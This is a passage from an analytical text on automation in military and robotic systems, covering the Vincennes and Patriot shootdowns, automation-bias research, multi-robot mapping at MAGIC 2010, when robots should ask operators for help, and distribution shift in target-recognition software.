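The second mistake concerned altitude. When the airliner was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the ship's decision-makers, began reporting that it was descending. His console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously altered the data to fit. Fogarty also offered a simpler possibility, that the coordinator had confused altitude with distance, which was falling. The evidence does not settle which explanation is right.

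The captain's air defence adviser could have checked the altitude on his console. Instead he passed on what he had heard from colleagues, later explaining that he "had no reason to doubt them". The captain was following the gunboats on large screens that could not show altitude in real time. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but the investigation could not establish that they had reached this view independently. If they had only heard the coordinator's report, their agreement was not additional evidence of a descent.

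Some later accounts blame a reused track number. The airliner's track number did change from 4474 to 4131, and one operator briefly called up 4474 when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported a similar speed, 445 knots, for the airliner, which was flying at about 380. Fogarty did not connect the 448 and 445 figures, and he found that no two aircraft had shared a number on the data link between ships.

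The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time one of the ship's guns jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment to the floor. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, judged that the captain had less than a minute to make the final decision.

The frigate Sides was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Two of its crew recalled identifying it as a pilgrim flight, and its captain judged it harmless. The available data were therefore enough to judge the aircraft correctly, although Sides was not in a gun battle and the airliner was not heading straight for it.

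The senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis data alone, and Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that altitude was decisive. He argued that the captain would have had to treat the aircraft as hostile anyway, because it was unidentified, approaching from a military airfield during a battle and ignoring warnings. But the captain already knew most of this when he held fire at 20 miles, so it seems more likely that the false report of a descent helped persuade him to fire.

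Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the identification indicator follow the selected track. Both changes addressed how correct data had failed to reach the captain.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Aegis crew was responsible for identifying aircraft in 1988, but the US Army's Patriot air defence system classified targets automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

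The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the accident. The radar detected an aircraft descending towards its base, and the battery sent an identification query but received no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could send encrypted queries but had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted method that all coalition aircraft used.

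Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The system's programmers had written broad criteria to cover many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry board concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but not to spot false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only an indirect radio link to headquarters and a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. The board found that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet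 Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, so the procedures themselves were part of the problem.

The second loss, on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes it as a misunderstanding about what the system would do next. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for decades. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After the Tornado loss, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which gave them a chance to check again before any shot.

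Patriot then displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge ordered crews to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes the interceptor's seeker found no missile and locked onto the F/A-18 instead.

Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. A press report in the AI Incident Database instead describes a US Central Command finding that a battery mistook the jet for a missile and that headquarters then labelled the jet's path as a missile track. The classification was wrong in both accounts, but only Hawley's explains how an order to prepare became an order to fire.

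The low base rate of enemy missiles made such errors likely. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000, but those two made up 18% of the 11 engagements. A crew told only that Patriot almost never misidentifies a friendly aircraft could easily have trusted a warning on its screen too much.

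The task force called for more operator control and better identification equipment, since the existing equipment was already known to perform poorly in exercises. Hawley reports that the Army later added checks before firing and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but that training remained too short and similar mistakes kept occurring in tests. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is effectively fully automatic, even with a person at the controls.

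### Misuse, disuse and mode confusion

In 1997 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley introduced terms for problems like these. Misuse is relying on automation more than its performance justifies. Disuse is relying on it too little, for example by switching off an alarm after many false warnings. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a task without considering the effect on the people who remain responsible for it.

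Hawley identifies misuse as a major cause of the Patriot losses, and the Army's decision to use fast automatic firing in crowded airspace also fits the definition of abuse. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a Cold War system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to operate in lower airspace full of friendly aircraft, where its rigid rules handled ambiguous cases poorly.

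The Vincennes case is harder to classify. The officers asked each other instead of checking the altitude display, which resembles disuse because Aegis had better information than the spoken reports. But nobody had decided that Aegis was unreliable. Encouraging the officers to trust Aegis more would not have helped much by itself if they had no time to read its consoles.

The F/A-18 loss was a case of mode confusion, in which an operator expects a machine to behave as it would in a different setting. The faulty code reading on Vincennes was similar in one respect. The operator had selected the airliner, but his indicator was still receiving signals from near the airport. Both operators acted sensibly for the state they thought the equipment was in.

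Research on airline cockpits suggests that this problem also affects well-trained civilians. In simulator work in the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods found that even experienced pilots had gaps in their understanding of flight-computer modes, particularly in unusual situations. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also concludes from aviation cases that interfaces can mislead highly trained users, and recommends consistent design. A Patriot display reading "ready will fire automatically" might have prevented the misunderstanding without requiring the officer to remember the mode.

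### Complacency and automation bias

Misuse often begins as a lapse of attention. Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993 by giving 40 people three tasks in a simulated flight. Participants had to steer by hand, manage fuel by hand, and catch any engine faults missed by an automatic monitoring system. The system's reliability stayed constant for some groups and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

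After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures, which the researchers called complacency. When engine monitoring was the only task, people did it very well whatever the pattern of reliability. The problem therefore came from competing tasks as well as any trust in the machine, since a steady machine gave people with other things to do little reason to check it. Patriot crews, whose job an Army general described as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by one minute of panic, had fewer competing tasks than these volunteers but much longer waits.

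Automation bias means following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers usually also use the term for failing to act because the machine gave no warning. In a 1999 flight simulation, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants an otherwise accurate aid that missed some events visible on their instruments. These participants responded correctly to 59% of the missed events, compared with 97% for participants without the aid. Many also followed wrong instructions from the aid even though their instruments contradicted it.

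Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They found evidence of both in experts as well as beginners. Neither simple practice nor instructions to be careful reliably removed the effects, and working in teams did not remove automation bias. Seeing automation fail seems to help more. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey, people who had seen an aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, although some still followed a wrong one.

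The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had little evidence that the system was wrong. They could not see the aircraft, received no reply to their query, and had only a limited view of other air traffic. Their decision is therefore not a clear example of automation bias, and telling them to be less biased would not have given them the missing information. Many later studies, including experiments on AI advice since 2014, have had to distinguish unreasonable trust from reasonable trust in bad information.

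### What an alarm should mean to an operator

A rational operator begins with the odds of a target before the alarm and multiplies them by the strength of the evidence:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

In the noisier launcher case, the software flags 77% of launchers and 23% of other vehicles, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by about 3.4, from 1:99 to 3.4:99. The probability rises from 1% to about 3%, so a flagged vehicle is still almost certainly harmless.

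The absence of an alarm lowers the odds that a vehicle is a launcher, multiplying them by 23/77, or about 0.3. That leaves roughly one launcher among every 340 unflagged vehicles. The operator should therefore examine flagged vehicles first, but should not treat a flag as grounds for a strike. At one minute per vehicle, examining all 232 flagged vehicles would take almost four hours. A launcher that can leave within minutes may be gone by then, but the flags still help the operator choose where to look in the time available.

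A second observation with unrelated errors would raise the odds further, but repeating the first observation would not. Three independent alarms of the noisier kind would multiply the odds by about 39 and raise the probability to 28%, while three people repeating one alarm would leave it at 3%. The crew of the Vincennes faced this problem when the F-14 report spread over the ship's voice circuits. Several people believed the report, mostly because of a single indicator reading.

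The same method shows that some of the other evidence against Flight 655 was weak. An attacking pilot would probably not have answered the warnings. Fogarty concluded that the airliner's pilot probably wasn't listening to the emergency frequency, because he was busy with take-off and talking to air traffic control. If silence was likely in both cases, it should barely have changed the odds. A steady climb was better evidence, and it favoured an airliner, because an attacker closing in to use bombs would have had more reason to descend. Crowe noted, however, that the aircraft could still have attacked from its actual altitude.

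### How people respond to false alarms and misses

James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a task and interrupted them with alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were real.

Answering only some of the alarms is usually not a sensible compromise. If every alarm carries the same information, either all of them are worth answering or none are. A drone operator who checked a random 3% of the 232 flagged vehicles would check about seven and find, on average, fewer than 0.25 launchers. Choosing which alarms to check makes sense only when something else, such as a vehicle's size or location, distinguishes them.

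False alarms and misses should also have different effects on trust. In work published in 2004, Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting as if a target is present after an alarm, from reliance, which is acting as if no target is present when there is no alarm. A rational operator's compliance depends on what share of alarms are real, while reliance depends on how often a target is absent when there is no alarm. The drone operator should be slow to believe a flag but quite willing to leave unflagged vehicles alone.

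Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley (2007) tested whether compliance and reliance are independent. They asked 32 students to do a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automatic aid. The aid tended to raise false alarms for some students and to miss problems for others. Misses mainly reduced reliance, as expected. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more than misses did. Stephen Rice and McCarley found a similar pattern in 2011.

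False alarms may do this because people notice them and conclude that the aid is generally poor. After wasting effort on dozens of false flags, the drone operator might ignore new ones and waste more effort searching the unflagged vehicles, where launchers are even rarer. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false flags but miss more launchers.

The effect is not universal. In 2009 Wickens and colleagues examined 495 collision warnings at US air traffic control centres, of which 45% were false. Centres with more false warnings had more cases where controllers did not respond, but the researchers found no sign that controllers ignored real warnings or responded to them more slowly. Controllers often corrected the aircraft's course before the warning sounded. Their own radar picture and years of practice let them tell which warnings mattered, which an operator with only the alarm cannot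 do.

### How reliable an aid has to be

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies to estimate how reliable an imperfect diagnostic aid must be for people to perform better with it than without it. Performance improved as reliability rose, and a line fitted to the results crossed from harm to benefit at about 70% reliability. The uncertainty was roughly 14 percentage points in either direction, so 70% is only an approximate threshold.

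It is slightly puzzling that such a point exists, because an aid that is right 60% of the time in a balanced yes-or-no task still provides some information, and people could always ignore it. If it makes them worse, they must be giving it too much weight or spending too much effort on it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* places the threshold nearer 75%, equivalent to a d′ of 1.35, and notes that people may continue to depend on an aid below that level even when ignoring it would improve their performance. People can also rely too little on a good aid, so that the person and aid together do better than the person alone but less well than if the person always followed the aid.

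Wickens and Dixon also found that reliability mattered more when people had a heavy workload. This fits the complacency experiments, because someone with a second task has less attention for checking. A 2013 meta-analysis by Jonathan Rein and colleagues supported the general relationship between reliability and performance. The evidence for a universal limit at 70% is weaker, since the break-even point must depend on how well people do alone and how serious each error is.

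Alarms are also less likely to be real when targets are rare. With its midway threshold, the noisier launcher software is right about 77% of the time, slightly above the estimated limit. If half the vehicles were launchers, 77% of its alarms would be real. With 10 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, only 3% are. The aid then seems almost always wrong to its operator, although its sensor and threshold are the same. Results from laboratory tasks with frequent targets therefore cannot show that a 77% reliable aid will help in the launcher search. A commander needs the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and an estimate of the base rate.

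### How much to automate

Besides reliability, designers choose how much of the task the machine performs, known as the degree of automation. At the lowest degree, a machine gathers or highlights information. At higher degrees it interprets the information, then recommends or selects an action, and at the highest it carries out the action. Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments on the degree of automation in a 2014 meta-analysis.

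More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it worsened people's awareness of the situation and their performance when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when automation went from helping people interpret information to choosing an action for them. For the drone crew, this is the difference between outlining a vehicle that resembles a launcher and displaying "strike recommended". With only the outline, the operator still has to decide what to do, and so is more likely to understand the software's mistakes.

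A crew facing many ballistic missiles at once cannot direct every interception by hand, and Hawley accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation. The result therefore does not mean that less automation is always safer. The expected net effect of automation depends on how often the machine fails, how harmful a failure is and how much the team gains the rest of the time. In Iraq, Patriot crews used a mode suited to mass attack while almost everything in the sky was friendly.

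Later evidence on the trade-off is mixed. In a 2020 paper, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested licensed nuclear power plant operators in a full-scale simulator and did not find the pattern that the meta-analysis predicted. They questioned whether results from simpler laboratory tasks apply to complex work. Trained operators with detailed displays and familiar procedures may be able to stay involved even when a machine does more. Neither the laboratory volunteers nor the nuclear operators closely match the Patriot crews of 2003, who worked with complex equipment but, by Hawley's account, had too little experience with it.

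## Gaps in what a robot team knows: mapping, delays and asking for help, 2004 to 2026

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had poor information about the air traffic around it. Ground robots have a similar problem on every mission. Their sensors can't detect what is behind the next wall, and they often have to drive on before anyone has mapped that area. What they saw a minute ago may have changed, and their reports may reach the rest of the team late or not at all.

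Early contests for driverless vehicles avoided much of this difficulty. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held its Grand Challenges in 2004, 2005 and 2007, first in the desert and then on city streets. The teams had detailed maps, and the winning cars relied heavily on GPS, which works badly indoors and which an enemy can jam.

*Distributed Multirobot Exploration, Mapping, and Task Allocation* (Vincent, Fox and Ko, 2008) describes teams of up to 100 robots that searched unmapped areas with no existing communications network. In *Distributed Multi-robot Exploration and Mapping* (Fox, Ko and colleagues, 2006), robots started from different unknown places and checked their positions relative to each other to keep the shared map consistent.

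### The MAGIC competition of 2010

In November 2010, the Australian and US militaries held a harder test in Adelaide, the Multi-Autonomous Ground robot International Challenge (MAGIC). Five finalist teams explored and mapped a showground 500 metres square, part indoors and part outdoors, and dealt with simulated bombs and hostile people. Their only advance information came from aerial photographs and a brief walk through one section. Each team had two human operators at a ground station, and the judges deducted points for the time the operators spent interacting with the robots.

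*Progress towards multi-robot reconnaissance and the MAGIC 2010 Competition* (Olson, Strom and colleagues, 2012) gives a full account of the methods and failures of the winning team, which the University of Michigan led. Under the rules, a robot that came within 2.5 metres of a bomb set it off, and a team that lost a civilian lost all its points for that phase. The organisers supplied a feed of people's positions, like one from a drone overhead, but deliberately left out anyone under trees or a roof and did not distinguish hostile people from civilians. To tell them apart, a robot had to get close enough to see whether a person's overalls were red or blue.

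Michigan brought 14 robots, twice as many as any rival, at $11,500 each. Seven robots per operator is a high ratio. In a US Army report on future combat vehicles, Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020) describe a concept with seven people for one manned vehicle and two robotic ones. The tasks differ, though, because those vehicles would fight, while a MAGIC robot neutralised a bomb by shining a laser pointer at it.

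Two people could not watch 14 video streams, and the radios could not have carried that much video, so the robots detected bombs themselves. They also avoided the bombs without waiting for orders, because a message to the ground station and back could take too long.

### How one robot's error spreads

*Exploration and Mapping with Autonomous Robot Teams* describes robots that each produced a "maplet", a small map of the robot's immediate surroundings, every 1.4 seconds. A computer at the ground station combined the maplets by comparing pairs of them to find the shift and rotation at which their walls overlapped best. Each match became a link, such as "maplet A is six metres east of maplet B", with a stated uncertainty. The robots' wheel and motion sensors supplied more links.

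The links never agreed exactly, so the software chose the positions that minimised the total squared disagreement, giving more weight to the more precise links. Because each robot was at the centre of its own maplet, the same calculation also located the robots.

This method averages out small random errors well, but it also spreads large ones. Suppose a robot drives 100 metres down a street in ten equal legs, and the software then wrongly matches a doorway at the end with a similar one that other robots have firmly placed at the 70-metre mark. If the software gives the match much more weight than the wheel measurements, it minimises the squared error by shortening every leg by 3 metres. The map then shows a 70-metre street with no obvious break, and any maplets linked to that street move too.

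A stricter test for matches would have rejected some true ones. Michigan's software instead held each match back until it formed a loop with others. If place A links to B, B to C and C back to A, the three movements together should lead back to the starting point. Two wrong links can cancel out, though Olson and colleagues found this to be rare. It is probably more common in places with rows of identical stalls or doors, where one resemblance can produce several false matches that agree with each other.

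The team also stopped using GPS because, near large buildings, the receivers were sometimes about 70 metres off while reporting a good fix. The mapping software would have given these readings far too much weight, as the Kalman filter did with the wrong variance for its damaged sensor.

The shared map stayed at the ground station because all the robots shared one slow radio channel. Each robot planned its path from its own last 15 seconds of scans and discarded anything older, because errors in its estimate of its own movement would by then have put obstacles in the wrong place. A robot boxed in by obstacles that were not there could stand still until they dropped out of its memory. But a robot could also get stuck in a dead end that the shared map already showed, unless the ground station guided it around.

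### When the operators had to step in

The robots needed little help with mapping in a tidy indoor warehouse, but the showground had kerbs, ledges and cable conduits on which they could get stuck. If a stuck robot's wheels kept turning, its wheel sensors recorded travel that had not happened. Early in the first phase, a severe error in one robot's estimate of its movement distorted the whole map. The operators paused the entire team to repair it, then released the robots slowly and steered them to places where new matches would realign the map. In the second phase, one false match warped part of the map.

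People can usually spot these errors because the map looks distorted. An operator could roll back recent automatic matches until the distortion disappeared, then choose two maplets for the software to align. This worked because the software stored the links and could recalculate the map without a bad one. A Kalman filter, by contrast, merges each reading into its estimate, so nobody can remove that reading later.

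The team did not record how often the operator did this on the day. Afterwards it replayed more than 70 minutes of data from the second phase while the same operator repeated his work. He added 175 links and averaged about two interactions a minute, mostly in bursts, with one gap of more than five minutes. *Exploration and Mapping with Autonomous Robot Teams* concludes that a single part-time operator could support the map. This is probably optimistic, because the replay was less stressful, the operator had seen the mission before, and a count of interactions does not include the effort of watching for trouble.

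The other operator, who assigned tasks, averaged 4.25 interactions a minute during the competition. His workload depended heavily on the opposition. The robots covered 59% of their distance on automatically assigned tasks in the first phase, 79% in the second and 16% in the third, when a hostile person patrolling near a civilian blocked the way until time ran out.

In an early version of the system, each robot had its own map display, and operators could manage no more than five or six robots. The shared map let two people run 14, but one robot's error could then stop all of them.

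### Old information

A correct report about a moving object becomes less useful with every second. Suppose the launcher crew's drone loses sight of a vehicle that can travel at up to 10 metres a second, and 12 seconds pass before it can look again. The vehicle may have gone up to 120 metres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle with an area of

π × 120² ≈ 45,000 square metres

The area grows with the square of the delay. After 24 seconds it is about 181,000 square metres, and after 28 it is as large as the MAGIC site. At 12 seconds, the circle is growing by about 7,500 square metres a second, so a camera that inspects 5,000 square metres a second would keep falling further behind. Knowing the terrain can help more than searching faster. If the vehicle has to stay on one road with no junctions, the crew has only 240 metres of road to search.

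A slow radio link has the same effect as a gap in observation. If a report takes 12 seconds to arrive, the vehicle may be 120 metres from the position reported. The operator can allow for this only if the display shows when the sensor took the reading, not just when the message arrived. One of Michigan's displays made old sightings of hostile people fade so that operators would not mistake them for current positions. Fading suits information that goes out of date in seconds, unlike entries in a target database, which may be years old.

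### Acting on a belief

The circle shows everywhere the vehicle could be, but some of those places are more likely than others. The standard way to plan with such probabilities is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. The robot cannot observe the state directly, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible state. After each action *a* and observation *o*, it updates the belief *b*:

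new b(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum covers every old state *s* from which the world could have moved to the new state *s′*. The first factor is the probability of the observation if *s′* is the true state, and the sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

Suppose a drone's software estimates a 60% chance that a launcher is in a barn and a 40% chance that it is in a wood. Over the next few minutes, a launcher in the barn has a 10% chance of moving to the wood, and one in the wood has a 20% chance of moving to the barn. The estimate becomes 62% barn and 38% wood. The drone then looks at the wood and sees nothing. Trees would hide a launcher half the time, so the software halves the wood's 38% and rescales both figures to total 100%, which gives 77% barn and 23% wood. A Kalman filter makes the same kind of update when a bell curve describes the uncertainty,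 but a bell curve cannot represent "either the barn or the wood".

A complete plan also assigns a reward or penalty to each action in each state and looks for the best expected total over time. An action that only provides information, such as a second look, can then be worth taking. Michigan's exploration planner was much simpler. It sent each robot to the nearby edge of the known area where it expected the most new ground for the least driving. It gave no credit for returning to a known place to correct the map, and Olson and colleagues think this omission accounted for a significant share of the task operator's commands.

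Exact planning soon becomes impractical. A site with 20 doors, each open or shut, has more than a million possible states, even without counting the robots' positions. Practical systems therefore simplify the problem or ask a person for help.

### When a robot should ask

Suppose a robot has to choose between two routes, and a wrong choice costs 10 minutes. Stopping to ask an operator costs 2 minutes, and for now the operator always knows the answer. If the robot's chance of being right is *p*, going ahead has an expected cost of

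(1 − p) × 10 minutes

If a robot is 70% confident, going ahead loses 3 minutes on average, so it should ask for help. At 85% confidence, the average loss is only 1.5 minutes, so it should go ahead. The break-even point is 80%.

*Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) applies similar reasoning to a drone that takes spoken instructions. When someone tells the drone to fetch the medicine, a language model estimates how likely each visible object is to be the target. If several remain plausible, the drone can compare their size or distance, or ask. A route planner then lists the possible routes and the doubtful obstacles each would have to pass through. The software works through every combination of answers to find the most efficient way to settle on a route, and asks only about obstacles that could change the choice.

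In the simulated tests, each question carried a penalty of 10 units plus 1 for every obstacle it covered. Suppose the short route is open only if the drone can pass both a fire and a net. Asking about both together adds a penalty of 12. Asking about the fire alone adds 11, and the drone needs a second question, for another 11, only if the fire is passable. If the chance of that is 5%, asking about the fire first has an expected penalty of 11.55, slightly less than asking about both together. If the chance is 20%, the expected penalty is 13.2, and the drone should ask about both at once.

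The team compared this method with a drone that asked about every uncertainty and one that asked nothing. In 25 simulated scenarios, both versions that asked questions always succeeded, while the one that asked nothing succeeded in 71% of runs in simple scenarios and 40% in complex ones. The team then flew a real drone in a 12-by-6-metre indoor arena, once for each of three spoken commands. The selective method again succeeded every time and cut the average number of questions from 2.7 to 1.3, which is the reported 51.9% cut in interaction cost.

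The study's other main result, a 25.4% cut in task time, comes from a separate mode in which the drone asks no questions. The drone watches a ground vehicle that a person controls remotely and estimates which task the person is heading for. It joins in if the task needs both vehicles, and otherwise usually does something else. The average time was 20.6 seconds, compared with 27.6 seconds for a drone that always went to the nearest unfinished task. This result supports anticipating a partner's movements, but it doesn't show that asking questions saves time.

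### When the person does not know

Fang and colleagues treat every answer as true, which is reasonable in a small arena they arranged themselves. Huang and colleagues point out that nobody on a battlefield has a complete understanding of the situation. An operator at a ground station may have little information beyond the robot's own camera picture.

In the route example, if the operator is right 90% of the time, the expected delay from asking rises to 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 minutes, so a robot that is 70% sure gains nothing by asking. If the operator is right only 80% of the time, the expected delay is 4 minutes, and the robot should go ahead without asking. But if that operator says "I don't know" instead of guessing wrongly, the robot falls back on its own choice, and the expected delay from asking is only 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6 minutes. An interface for answering robots should therefore make it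 easy for operators to say they don't know.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated a robot arm that has to work out why it failed and can ask a fallible helper. The helper is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. At the study's default costs, a perfect helper would be worth asking whenever the robot was less than 70% sure of the cause. With the fallible helper, the threshold falls to about 59%.

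None of the six small open AI models in the study followed this rule. Three of them asked every time, even as the penalty for a question rose from 1 to 10 units. When the helper described what it had seen instead of using the exact words of the listed options, accuracy fell from just under 80% to roughly 50% for two of the four models tested this way. The study did not test larger models, which may do better.

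The robot may also be able to get the information it needs from another of its own sensors, which is usually easier than interrupting someone. When an object slipped from the gripper, Pathak and Krishna's classifiers identified the cause 99% of the time from force sensors, but no more than 55% of the time from camera images.

A wrong answer can also override a safe decision. In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the assistant in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. Staying stopped would have been safer, and a second check before the car resumed might have prevented the mistake.

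### When everyone asks at once

The 2-minute figure for a question also holds only if someone is free to answer. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day. The cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that the delayed answers added to congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services, in one case delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes.

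The requests arrived at the same time because they had a common cause, and the same could happen to a robot team in smoke or after a map error. If 14 robots each send one operator a 2-minute question at once, the last answer comes after 28 minutes. Even a 5-minute wait lowers the break-even point in the route example from 80% to 50%, so the robot that is 70% sure should no longer ask, though it still would if its threshold were fixed at 80%.

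It is hard to tell how close civilian fleets are to this limit. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office asked seven US driverless-vehicle companies how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say.

One partial remedy is to vary the penalty for asking a question. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the penalty for interrupting is high just after the robot has asked something and then falls steadily. This protects a person from repeated questions by one robot, but the penalty would also have to rise when other robots are waiting.

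A program can also learn from experience when a robot would benefit from help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a program on 134 simulated missions to estimate whether a robot would make progress alone and whether a person's help would improve its progress. Twenty volunteers, mostly novices, then supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they also checked its object detections. The program raised 10.7 alerts per ten-minute session, compared with 17.0 for a rule that raised an alert whenever the robot stopped or found no new ground for several seconds. The area explored rose from 596 to 678 square metres, and the volunteers reported a lower workload.

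The share of alerts that led to useful help rose from 47% to 63%, but more than a third of alerts still did not lead to useful help. Each volunteer also looked after only one robot. Jiang and colleagues did not study several robots competing for one person's attention, which they leave for future work.

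## Changing environments: learned target recognition, weather, camouflage and jamming, 2012 to 2026

A robot can request help only when its software detects uncertainty. Recognition software trained on examples often reports high confidence in scenes unlike its training data, so it may give no warning when an operator most needs one.

### From written rules to learned ones

Patriot classified a British Tornado as a missile using rules that programmers had written, so the inquiry board could read the rules and conclude that they were too broad. Since about 2012, engineers have increasingly trained recognition software on labelled pictures instead of writing rules. That year a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses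 for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry.

A neural network contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program feeds it a labelled picture, compares its output with the label, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this millions of times. Nobody specifies which features the network should use. If most of the training pictures of launchers show sand and most pictures of lorries show tarmac, the network can reduce its error by responding to sand. It will then do well on test pictures from the same collection but badly on launchers parked on tarmac.

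The Modern War Institute at West Point (2026) compares this process to a small child learning to recognise cars. It notes that algorithms can surpass people in the volume of data they handle, "but not necessarily in accuracy".

Even small differences from the training data can reduce a network's accuracy. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures than on the original test set.

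### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their correct labels do not. For example, snow softens a launcher's outline and whitens its background, but the correct label is still "launcher".

In a label shift, the base rate changes. Suppose engineers trained the launcher software on equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, and its confidence was well calibrated on that mixture. A confidence of 90% then means odds of 9 to 1. In the drone's search area, with 99 other vehicles for every launcher, the odds are 99 times lower:

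9 × 1/99 = 0.09

The probability is about 8%. The software is as good as before at telling vehicles apart, and engineers can correct its confidence with this one multiplication if they have a fair estimate of how rare launchers are.

In a concept shift, the same appearance comes to mean something else. Suppose a net over a vehicle has been a reliable sign that it belongs to an army. If farmers start putting nets over their tractors to protect them from drones, the net becomes a much weaker sign, and software trained on the old pictures can mistake the tractors for military vehicles. More pictures with the old labels would not help, so someone has to find out which netted vehicles are military and relabel them.

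### What weather does

Fog and snow both lower a classifier's accuracy, but for different reasons. In fog, the contrast between a vehicle and its background falls exponentially with distance. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. By that definition, a camera 1 km from a vehicle receives 68% of the contrast when visibility is 10 km, but only 14% when visibility is 2 km.

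Fog removes information that training cannot restore. A network trained on foggy pictures may make better use of what remains and report lower confidence, but the crew may still need radar or a closer look. Snow often leaves enough information for a person to recognise a tank, but a network trained on desert pictures fails because the scene differs from those pictures. Training it on snowy pictures can recover much of the lost accuracy.

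Small equipment details can also affect tracking. In an interview with The Wire China, the journalist Katrina Manson described US drone boats with a single camera, where a drop of sea spray on the lens could interrupt tracking. Adding a second lens would be simpler than improving the algorithm.

Software that recommends actions can also fail to account for weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes an experiment, reported in September 2025, in which an algorithm produced a plan of attack in 10 seconds, while a person took 16 minutes. Some of the algorithm's plans proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, when cloud may hide the target from the weapon's seeker. Despite the algorithm's speed, a person still had to check each plan against the forecast.

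### The Air Force test of 2021

In a US Air Force test, an experimental target recognition program's confidence far exceeded its accuracy after its sensor data changed. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021) reports that the program performed well at first, when its data came from a sensor searching at an oblique angle for one surface-to-surface missile. It next received data from another sensor, which searched for multiple missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said the program was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own confidence was 90%.

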